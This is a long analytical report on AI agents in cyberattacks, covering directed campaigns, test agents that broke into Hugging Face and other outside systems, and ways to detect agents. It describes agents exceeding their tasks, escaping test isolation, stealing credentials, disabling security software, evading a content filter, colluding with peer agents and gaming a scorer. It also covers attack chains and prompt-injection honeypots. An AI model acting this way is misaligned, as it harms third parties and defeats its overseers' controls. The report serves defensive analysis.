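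When security software blocked one of its exploits, the agent changed its approach without asking the operator. When the software blocked a tool for sending traffic out of the network, the agent wrote a replacement. The FortiGate operator, by contrast, gave up at such obstacles. An agent that can write and test new code during an attack depends less on its operator's skill.

The most serious harm reportedly came from a configuration gap. The agent's records describe a hospital database that still had its default login and held millions of patient records. They also describe subscriber billing data, a healthcare organisation's Windows directory and about 80 backups from a system that monitored the telecom's customers. If the records about the database are accurate, patching BroadWorks would have blocked the route this agent used, but the hospital's data would have remained exposed to anyone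 else on that network.

It is uncertain how much of this is real. Malbear doesn't say whether it checked the claims with any victim, whether the data left the network or whether the agent breached all 13 organisations. Agents sometimes report successes they haven't had, and this one was also scoring itself. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that the operator had set up the attack as a game, in which the agent awarded itself points for each break-in and had reached 3,725. Because the agent kept the score itself, the score isn't evidence of what it achieved. The transcripts are better evidence because they include the output of its tools.

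Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* (2026) reports that on 10 November, two days after Malbear published, CISA added the BroadWorks flaw to its list of flaws under active attack. This listing is outside support for the claim that intruders were using the flaw, but it is not evidence about the patient records.

### Other directed campaigns

Anthropic disclosed the first well-known case of this kind in November 2025. A group that it calls GTG-1002 and links to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People set the objectives, reviewed the output and stepped in at key decisions. The estimate doesn't measure how much control people had, since a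 person who does 1 per cent of the work may still decide whether a target is attacked.

From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, one operator attacked nine Mexican government agencies. Claude Code broke into systems and moved through the networks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the results and suggested next steps, which the operator passed to Claude. Check Point (2026) cites industry reports of 5,317 AI-executed commands over 34 sessions. A company executive nevertheless told reporters that such attacks did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking (Defense One, 2026).

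In the spring of 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works from the command line, to control eight computers in a dental clinic. The security company TrendAI read the logs of more than 200 sessions between 19 March and 21 April, in which the criminal wrote 11 per cent of the text and Gemini wrote the rest. When security software began blocking the old connections, the agent moved the operation to a new server in six minutes, fixing errors as it went, according to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026).

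Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so it can't show how common such attacks are. In most of the cyber cases, agents carried out the operation while people mainly set targets and reviewed results, according to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* (2026).

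The intruders in one of these cases match public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and Britain link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least two makers of drone components. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* reports that they also gained administrative access at three or more providers of hotel Wi-Fi and sent guests' traffic through their own servers. Microsoft had separately described the same hotel technique, so this part of the account is better supported than most. This is also one of the few cases in which intruders used their control of network equipment to attack the people whose traffic passed through it.

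Another case involves suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. This search and a similar one of GitHub accounts supplied the first login for most of that person's confirmed intrusions. In a separate attack, agents took about 34 hours to collect login tokens for more than 40 organisations, according to IT Masters Mag's *Hackers usan AI Claude para ciberataques* (2026).

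On 30 October, Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers in incidents it had helped to investigate had also abused HexStrike and Cairn, which, like ARTEX, are open-source frameworks for penetration testing.

### Whether an agent has stayed hidden for months

The FortiGate operator abandoned difficult targets, unlike Volt Typhoon, which persists with them. To match Volt Typhoon, an agent would have to keep its access for months, avoid discovery, and decide for itself when to act and when to do nothing. No agent in these campaigns did all three.

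The Mexican campaign lasted longest, at about seven weeks, but a person kept passing information between the two models. The criminal controlled the clinic's computers for at least a month and also returned almost every day. The computers contacted the criminal's server every five seconds, which was poorly suited to avoiding detection. Operation Snowball ran for just over two weeks. In an intrusion connected with the security company Barracuda, ARTEX agents started from an unused cloud key and compromised about ten cloud accounts, but defenders noticed after 44 hours.

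Still, much of what patient intruders do would suit a program. During its long stays, Volt Typhoon mainly waited, returning occasionally to steal fresh passwords. An agent doesn't get bored, and it costs almost nothing while idle. The framework can store notes on the victim, so the model needs no memory of the victim between visits. The criminal in the dental clinic case kept the whole operation in three text files totaling about five kilobytes, and a new session could rebuild it from them.

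Midnight Blizzard's agents already did some of the maintenance that a long intrusion needs. They checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, rebuilt it if so, and repeated this after each new detection. In one ConnectWise customer's tenant, somebody planted credentials that would stay valid until 2028. Unless someone removes them, whoever holds them can stay out of the network for a year and then sign in. Both practices make a long intrusion easier, though neither shows that an agent decided to wait.

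The main argument on the other side concerns the number of things an agent does. Let q be the chance that any one action leads to discovery, and n the number of actions. If the actions are independent, the intruder remains undiscovered with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q, the chance that any one action gets an intruder caught, is one in 10,000. An intruder who takes ten actions a week then has about a 97 per cent chance of going undetected for six months, while one who takes 1,000 actions a day has about a 5 per cent chance of going undetected for a month. These figures are invented, and real alarms often go unread, but the example shows why a small rate of mistakes matters far more for an intruder who acts often.

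Today's agents tend to keep acting. ARTEX's planner starts again after every update until it reaches the goal, so nothing obvious would make the framework pause. In tests, agents also kept pursuing dead ends. To hold access without drawing attention, an agent must recognise that it is often best to do nothing, and the usual tests don't reward that.

But the operators' aims may explain as much as the agents' abilities. Most of these people wanted something they could sell, and had little to gain by waiting once they could reach the data. Espionage groups have better reasons to wait, so the Midnight Blizzard case is the most relevant. However, it is unclear how long any single victim stayed compromised, and people in the group still directed the work.

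Agents that stay hidden for months are also less likely to appear in the record. Many of these campaigns came to light because the operator left a server open, and someone capable of hiding for months is less likely to make that mistake. ARTEX had also been public for only about four months when the FBI issued its notice, so no ARTEX intrusion could have lasted six months by then. The median espionage case in Mandiant's figures took 122 days to discover, so if a group had started a quiet intrusion with ARTEX in August, there would be at least an even chance that nobody had found it by mid-November.

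Agents seem likely to soon handle the upkeep of a long intrusion while people make a few decisions, and this may already have happened. There is much less reason to think an agent can manage a long intrusion alone. It would need to go months without the loops and false conclusions that still spoil many short attacks, in a network where people might be watching.

### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Degree of autonomy | Way in | Result | Who established it |
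|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls, January–February 2026 | Assistance | Configuration gaps: exposed management pages, weak passwords, no second factor | Over 600 firewalls; several organisations' Windows accounts copied | AWS, mainly from the operator's files |
| Three ARTEX campaigns, 2026 | Delegation | Mixed, including software flaws and publicly readable files | 3 usable certificates, about 6,000 working game logins, no cryptocurrency | Check Point, from exposed databases |
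| ConnectWise customers, October 2026 | Delegation, apparently with scripts | Stolen application credential | 162 tenants confirmed; successful sign-ins at over 300 | Huntress for the counts, Microsoft for the use of ARTEX |
| Operation Snowball, autumn 2026 | Delegation | Software flaw, then reportedly a default database login | Telecom breached; claims about patient records unverified | Malbear Labs, from the agent's transcripts |
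| GTG-1002, 2025 | Delegation, with people making key decisions | Vulnerabilities of unspecified kinds | About 30 targets, a small number breached | Anthropic |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025–February 2026 | Delegation, with close direction | Unclear | Nine agencies breached | Industry reports cited by Check Point |
| Dental clinic, March–April 2026 | Delegation, with close direction | Unclear | Eight computers and access to the clinic's database | TrendAI, from session logs |
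| Midnight Blizzard, reported September 2026 | Delegation of many tasks | Several, including phishing | Over 20 targets; email and drone software stolen | Anthropic; Microsoft separately described the hotel attacks |
| Suspected ShinyHunters members, reported September 2026 | Delegation | Mostly leaked or stolen credentials | Login tokens for over 40 organisations, among other thefts | Anthropic |

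## Agents that entered systems nobody told them to attack

In all of those campaigns, a person decided to attack somebody. During 2026, companies and researchers also reported agents that broke into outside systems, or tried to, without being told to. Most of these agents were taking a test or apparently looking up facts for one. In each case, the tester's settings affected whether the agent could reach the outside system, and the target's settings affected whether it could get in.

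### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system that broke into some of the servers behind the company's live service. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the attack came from agents running on an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it through previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied their software packages.

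The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them to the others. Anyone else who looked in the dataset could have used them. The agents also took over a rented machine at the cloud company Modal and worked from there. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that a customer had let anyone on the internet run code on its machines without logging in.

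On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose its own files, including credentials for the live service. Agents eventually used a second flaw to run commands on 41 of the programs that process datasets. Both flaws were errors in Hugging Face's code, so comparing settings with a baseline would probably have missed them.

After that, the agents relied mainly on permissions. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reviews the timeline Hugging Face published on 27 July and finds that the agents rarely needed another software flaw. The table lists the main weaknesses they used. A cluster is a group of servers that Kubernetes manages together.

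| What the agents used | The weakness | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud metadata service | A compromised program could obtain its server's credentials | The server's own identity |
| A storage component's permissions | It could start programs anywhere in the cluster | Full control of 11 servers |
| An internal connector's credential | Several clusters shared it, and it carried full rights | Administrator's access |
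| A key for signing identity tokens | A cluster administrator could read it | Tokens that other services accepted as genuine |
| A VPN key | It was enough to add an outside machine | A place on the internal network |

The storage component's permissions are an example of an overly broad cloud role. They allowed it to start new programs anywhere in the cluster, including ones with full access to the underlying server. The cluster accepted the agents' requests because its rules permitted them.

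The signing key did more lasting harm than a stolen token would have. A token stops working when it expires, but the agents could use the key to make new ones that no server had a record of issuing. Replacing the key helps only once every service stops accepting the old one.

Hugging Face restricted network access to its code repositories. The agents got past those restrictions by using a stolen VPN key to add the rented machine at Modal to Hugging Face's internal network. If the VPN had also required an administrator to approve each new machine, the stolen key might not have been enough.

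The two companies give slightly different accounts of how much control the agents gained. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as saying that they gained administrator's rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI says that they had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, though it elsewhere describes that access as read-only, and that they had a program with full access to the underlying server in another. Hugging Face's account is probably the better evidence because the company could examine its own servers.

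The agents downloaded four private code repositories. According to a Hugging Face statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names suggest a link to the tests. The agents could also write to some of the company's code, and one proposed a change to it. Restrictions on what the build system would run helped keep altered code out of the live service.

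Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, about two and a half of which they spent inside its infrastructure. Its monitoring system connected the suspicious events but didn't raise the alert's priority or call the engineers on duty that weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

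### What OpenAI had left open

Until early July, many of OpenAI's test runs shared a credential for the package server, and agents used it to leave messages for each other there. OpenAI then removed the credential from new runs. But the agents still shared the server and could see traces of each other's activity, so they soon found another way to leave messages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to agents using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about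 and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities. That is reasonable for such a test, but it meant the network had to contain the agents without those filters.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of those had joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part. However, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

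Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to calculate the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. Hundreds of agents attacked another company partly to get round this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

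METR's conclusion about the motive seems stronger than Hugging Face's, because Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems. But the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the records.

Individual agents were sometimes cautious. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline was struck by how the agent mapped out what it could do without trying to break things. OpenAI describes an agent that confirmed it could run a command on a Hugging Face server but didn't run one. Soon afterwards, an agent used the same method to run one. One agent's restraint does little to protect a system if hundreds of others can read what it found and act on it.

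### Other breaches during tests

On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Financial Express' *Rise of rogue AI* says the tests should have been sealed off from the outside world. That isolation evidently failed, as OpenAI's did.

India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, described similar cases in October. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) reports that agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read confidential business records and personal data on live systems. The agents got in through configuration gaps and needed no new software flaw. They used credentials and connection settings that organisations had left in application configurations and public code, as well as cloud roles with excessive permissions.

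None of the Indian organisations noticed the intrusions. CERT-In learned of them because the AI companies reviewed their own tests and reported what they found. Owners elsewhere may also be relying on a tester to check its records and tell someone. The agents also found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations. A password left in public code remains available to any agent or person who searches there.

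CERT-In did not name or count the AI companies or the victims, so some of these cases may be ones that AI companies had already disclosed. Its list of weaknesses includes management interfaces open to the internet, but the list also covers a separate criminal campaign, so it doesn't show that an agent under test entered through such an interface.

### Looking for old divorce records

The agents in those tests were usually working on security exercises that involved hacking. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, and the company Corridor have found agents that tried similar things while looking up ordinary facts.

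On 28 May and 9 June, agents searched the online collections of Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. They sent their requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch a page on demand. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, counted 899 requests, including 13 that tested the site for weaknesses and apparently failed. The researchers don't confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, although the methods resemble those of agents they have linked to the company.

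Some of the 13 tried to turn on a debugging mode, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*. This mode shows developers a site's inner workings and should be off on a public site, so a correct setting may have stopped at least some of the attempts. Canada's cyber agency said it had no indication that anyone had compromised a government system.

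On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well models find obscure facts. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. At one point, the agents tried and failed to trick the site into ignoring its normal filters. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those fitted the question. The tag suggests that the agents were OpenAI's, though anyone can add such a tag.

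In an earlier report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe three more attempts in May and June, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents tried a few attacks on each after failing to get the data by normal means. The researchers link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own.

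On the day that report came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. But the researchers saw no sign that any of the three attempts had worked. Both accounts could be right, because the researchers had records only of requests that passed through a public scanning service, and would have missed an agent that reached a site another way.

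The scanning service, urlquery.net, opens web pages to check them for threats. The agents used it to get around limits on their own internet access. OpenAI's package server had a similar weakness because it could also fetch material from outside. An agent restricted to a short list of approved services may still be able to reach much of the internet if one of them fetches other addresses on request, so whoever sets the restriction should check each service for this.

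Models from companies other than OpenAI do this too. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists an October note by volunteers reporting that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past a registration requirement and a bot check on US Environmental Protection Agency services during benchmark runs. The volunteers didn't establish that any of the models succeeded.

### Routine office work

Records of these incidents rarely include the agents' exact instructions, which makes it hard to judge what led to the attacks. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the AI security company Irregular built a simulated corporate network and gave agents three office tasks. None of the agents' system prompts (their standing instructions) mentioned security or hacking.

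In the first task, a lead agent told a second agent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki. The second agent reported that the wiki had denied it access, but the lead agent would not accept this as a reason to stop. The second agent then found a secret key in the wiki's source code, used it to forge an administrator's session and got the document.

In the second, an agent had to download files to a backup server. One of the files was malware, so Microsoft's security software blocked it. The agent tried to turn off that software but lacked the rights. It then found an administrator's password in a script on the server, used it to turn the protection off and completed the download.

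In the third case, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. A user asked for a post that included a system password, and a filter blocked the post. The reviewing agent objected at first, but the writing agent argued that management had approved the content. Together they disguised the password in a form the filter didn't detect.

The first two tasks are good examples of overreach. The third is less clear. Irregular describes the user as malicious, so someone did ask for the password to appear in a public post, and the agents chose only how to evade the filter.

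Irregular reports attacks in "a meaningful fraction of runs", though its summary gives no exact rates. The experiments show that ordinary instructions can lead to such behaviour, but not how often an office should expect it. They also show settings that an owner can change. In the first two tasks, the agents used a key in source code and a password in a script, and they had tools for running almost any command. A backup agent limited to downloading files from approved addresses does not need a general command line.

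### Why the agents went further

In nearly all of these cases, the agents were pursuing something that their task called for, such as a file, a statistic or a passing score. They turned to attacks when the normal way of getting it failed. OpenAI's figures support this explanation. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, at least some of which are impossible. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

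(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them work for longer. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so the figures can't fully separate the effects of difficulty and time. But both patterns suggest that an agent with a broken task and a lot of time to work on it is more dangerous than one that can finish quickly or give up.

Unclear limits may explain some of the other cases. An agent looking for a statistic may have no instruction about what to do when a website blocks it. Irregular notes that many companies tell their agents to find a way past errors, and an agent can treat an access control as another error. In the Hugging Face case, though, METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and took part anyway.

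Clear instructions can still help. OpenAI repeated the test with the agent framework and instructions from its commercial products, which tell agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, agents compromised outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI changed the framework and the instructions together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. With the same reduction in July, about seven agents might have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven could still have been enough, because a single agent found the first flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

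Training probably made the behaviour more likely. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had far more permissions than it needed, took full control of the machine and changed the time. The training system rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI later found in a review that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model.

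That evidence comes from OpenAI's own review, and METR's investigation didn't cover training. Still, the evidence is consistent with what some outside critics say. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what they had been trained to do and that the isolation of the test environments was "extremely lax", according to Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026). Neither training nor poor isolation is enough on its own to explain the intrusions. Training can explain why a model tends to look for a way round an obstacle, but the agent must also meet an obstacle and have a route to someone else's system.

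Other agents made the problem worse. METR found that the agents generally tended to help their peers, and Irregular's lead agent kept pushing the second agent after the second agent had reported that access was denied. An owner who uses several agents together should therefore make sure that a refusal by one of them reaches a person, not only another agent.

### How simple the attacks were

Many security specialists say these attacks involved little that was new. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, argues that agents can overwhelm defences just by doing what human attackers already do, but faster. Akamai, a company that sells web security services, lists seven steps in the Hugging Face intrusion and says that none would have surprised a penetration tester in 2015. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory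 council, attributes the incident to negligence, not to a super-capable AI.

The reply is clearly right about the government websites, since the known attempts were few and basic, and the sites in Transluce and Corridor's records seem to have withstood them. It is only partly right about Hugging Face. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server and in Hugging Face's own code, and took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised program to high-level access across several clusters. The environments they attacked had a shared administrator's credential and a storage component that could start programs anywhere, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of them as "hardened".

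Simple attacks are still worrying, and they are a good reason to correct simple gaps. In the Indian cases, exposed credentials and broad permissions were enough for the agents to get in, and nobody at the affected organisations noticed.

These cases also suggest that small organisations may have something an attacker would want, though many assume they don't. A criminal with an agent compares the cost of a check with the money that access might bring. An agent that overreaches may pick a target because it holds a divorce record from 1905, or because its machine is convenient to work from. The Modal customer's data may have been worth nothing to a thief, but the agents used its machine, which was open to anyone on the internet, to attack somebody else.

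## Telling an AI agent from a person or a script

Hugging Face recognised that an agent system had broken into its servers, but it didn't know whose agents they were. Most owners have only a log of requests or logins, from which they must decide whether somebody is breaking in and, if so, whether a person, a fixed script or an agent is choosing the steps.

Finding out whether there is an intrusion is more urgent than finding out whether an AI agent was involved. If a firewall's log shows an administrator login that no administrator made, the owner has to end the session, change the password and save the logs, whoever or whatever logged in, and should not wait to find out which it was.

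Whether the attacker is an AI agent affects how the target's owner should respond. An agent that is blocked may try another route within minutes, so the owner should expect more attempts on the same target and may need to let software cut connections without a person's approval. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the provider can close the account, and its logs may show which files the agent read. If the agent escaped from a test, its operator may stop it as soon as the owner gets in touch.

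A report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026) lists six questions that defenders have to answer when detecting agents. One is whether an agent is staying within its authorised limits, which matters because many organisations now run their own agents. An agent that audits forty routers may log in to all of them within minutes and copy their configurations, much as an intruder would. Giving the agent its own account makes its logins easy to recognise, but an intruder who steals that account's password will look like the agent.

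### Signals in ordinary logs

An agent can act almost as fast as a script and change its plan as a person would. Most signals therefore help rule out either a person or a script, but not both, so an investigator usually needs at least two signals.

Response time is the easiest signal to measure. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, timed agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o as they attacked a test server. The agents' median response time was 1.06 seconds, too quick for a person to read a reply and type the next command. But the ordinary bots that attacked the researchers' public decoys had a median of 0.69 seconds. A short response time is therefore good evidence that the attacker isn't a person, but it doesn't reliably distinguish an agent from a script. Response times also depend on the model and on how much text it produces before it acts.

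An agent's request rate varies because the agent can write and run scripts. The log may then show a burst of requests, a pause while the model processes the results, and another burst of a different kind. daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild* summarises an experiment in which a web decoy recorded such a visit, with 58 requests over 19 minutes. The visitor was probably an agent, but a person who runs scripts and reads the output between runs would leave a similar pattern.

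Agents also tend to try many different things. The FBI describes ARTEX agents that requested more than 500 web directories, listed over 110,000 entries in a Windows directory, and tested the permissions of stolen cloud credentials in checks that took less than a second. A scanner can produce equally large counts, so the variety of attempts is more informative than their number. A visitor who looks for hidden pages, tests an upload form and then tries a leaked key seems to be choosing each step based on what it has already found.

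The owner can see that variety only by recognising that one visitor made all the attempts, which is hard if they come from many accounts or from addresses that look trustworthy. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who ran agents from a victim's cloud account, so the attacks on other organisations came from a legitimate company's addresses.

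A change of approach after a failure is better evidence that a script isn't responsible. Suppose a device rejects a request because a field is missing, and two seconds later the next request supplies that field. A script would do this only if its author had foreseen the error, and a person would rarely respond that fast. But many devices log that a request failed without logging its contents, so the owner may never see the change. Agents also don't always adapt. The Kimi agent that spent about ten rounds guessing passwords would have looked much like a script.

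Known frameworks can leave recognisable names and pieces of code. Google's November 2026 report on AI threats mentioned both, and the company has deployed rules that detect ARTEX by its behaviour and volume of activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Earlier in the year, Google's analysts found instruction files for an agent and a folder for its memory on an attacker's server. Similar files on a company's backup server would strongly suggest that an agent had worked there, but they would mean little on a programmer's laptop because ordinary coding agents use them too.

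These traces identify a tool but not its user's intentions, since authorised testers use the same frameworks as attackers. The absence of traces is even weaker evidence, because some attackers build their own frameworks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents' signatures to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks and to go out of date sooner, because agents can vary their code and behaviour.

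An agent also has to send its findings to a model. If it runs on a hijacked machine, that machine may connect to a model provider. A router or firewall rarely needs such a connection unless its owner has turned on an AI feature, so an unexplained one is worth investigating promptly. The connection is less telling on an office network, where staff may contact the same providers all day. If the agent framework runs on the attacker's own server, its traffic to the model never crosses the victim's network.

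Theft of a company's access to AI models can show up on its bill. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant handled several cases in which intruders used victims' cloud accounts to run models. In some, charges passed $100,000 in a single day. A spending alarm could catch this, though it wouldn't show what the thief used the model for.

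### Text that only a language model would follow

Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, used decoys to test visitors more directly. They modified an existing program that imitates a server with SSH remote login, planting messages in its welcome text, in the output of common commands and in some files. The messages asked the reader to do something unrelated to the attack. An ordinary bot doesn't interpret them, but a language model may take them for instructions. Xu and colleagues call this weakness instruction boundary collapse.

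If a visitor followed the planted text, the decoy asked for the visitor's original instructions. A curious person might also follow the text, so the researchers checked response times. They counted visitors who followed the text as potential agents, and those who also responded at an agent's speed, typically within about 1.7 seconds, as confirmed agents.

Reworr and Volkov ran the decoys at ten addresses in various countries. In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts to interact and eight potential agents. One of these had a median response time of 1.72 seconds and passed both tests. Another followed the planted text but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers think it was probably a person.

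The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has later totals, with data to December 2025. It lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, or about one potential agent for every 1.2 million interactions.

Neither number is a count of attackers. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, and six came from two almost identical addresses, so there may have been fewer than seven operators. A single address made 156,368 of the ordinary attempts.

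The decoys probably missed some agents, because planted text reveals only those that obey it. In the researchers' tests with GPT-4o, one style of message worked every time, while a cruder one worked in 6 to 82 per cent of tests, depending on the type of agent. Newer models may resist both. The decoys also offered only SSH, and an agent targeting a particular company would have no reason to visit them. The data end before ARTEX appeared, so they can't show how common agents were in late 2026.

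*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposes other defences that exploit language models' weaknesses. Planted text is safest on decoys, because an organisation's own agents might follow text planted on a live system.

### A decoy that posed as a model

Symantec's decoy imitated an AI service open to anyone on the internet. Attackers look for such services to run agents at the owner's expense. In the summer of 2026, the operators of one agent mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Amazon later collected ARTEX records in much the same way.

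The captured request defined about 74 tools, including some for scanning the internet, stealing databases and controlling hijacked machines. It allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. Symantec's decoy recorded these instructions but didn't carry them out. The capture is therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted, but not of whether the agent achieved it.

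By the time Symantec published its report on 21 October, the decoy had received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the visitors were checking for a model, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed configuration files, and a simple script can do all of that, so these figures are not a count of agents. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) takes its title from a question that visitors kept sending to decoys to find out whether a model would answer.

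Other large totals need the same caution. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026. Those sessions belonged to two reconnaissance campaigns.

The same article also reports a much smaller count that is more informative about agents. Between March and May 2026, sensors run by the company Zenity Labs recorded three operators taking over exposed model servers. One loaded an attack framework called Strix and directed it at a French auction site, and another loaded HexStrike. Zenity blames default settings. Ollama, a popular program for running models, doesn't require a password, and a similar program called LiteLLM requires one only if an administrator turns that on. A company that leaves such a server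 open may end up supplying the model for an attack on somebody else.

### The agent that failed at Perplexity

In late October 2026, an attacker directed an agent at Perplexity, an AI search company. The attacker wanted credentials for Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models. Perplexity published its account of the attack on 2 December.

The attacker created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October and sent few requests at first. On 2 November, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, trying about 28,000 guessed addresses on Perplexity's API. Perplexity Computer, the company's own agent platform, detected the activity in the application logs and alerted the security team.

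No single account showed the full extent of the probing. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent switched to a new account whenever it reached the request limit. It used more than 40 accounts and about 290 internet addresses. Perplexity's system connected the accounts through shared internet addresses, email domains and outside servers, according to Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026).

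The agent tried to get credentials from the cloud metadata service through Perplexity's link-fetching features. This failed because Perplexity checks a link's destination when it connects and refuses internal ones. Other checks blocked attempts to gain administrator rights and to reach other customers' data. None of these controls depended on knowing that the attacker was an agent.

The agent also guessed the names of files that might contain secrets. AWS's logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours, or about four a minute, whereas the sweep of 2 November had peaked at more than 200 requests a second. An alarm triggered only by high request rates would have missed these lookups, but one triggered by repeated requests for nonexistent secret files could have caught them at either speed.

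During the response, Perplexity tightened its network restrictions and had its agent platform review the attacker's activity at regular intervals for more than five days. The probing stopped between 6 and 8 November.

The logs were good evidence of an attack but less clear evidence of an agent, because a script can also try 28,000 guessed addresses. Perplexity found much stronger evidence of an agent on 4 November, when it examined an outside server that several of the probes pointed to. The attacker had left more than 10,000 files there, open to anyone. The files showed that the operation ran on the Cairn framework and that, in one campaign, a single agent had created 276 further tasks by itself in 19.5 hours.

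Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the agent had marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but 19 of those became starting points for later tasks. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep monitoring after a block has worked.

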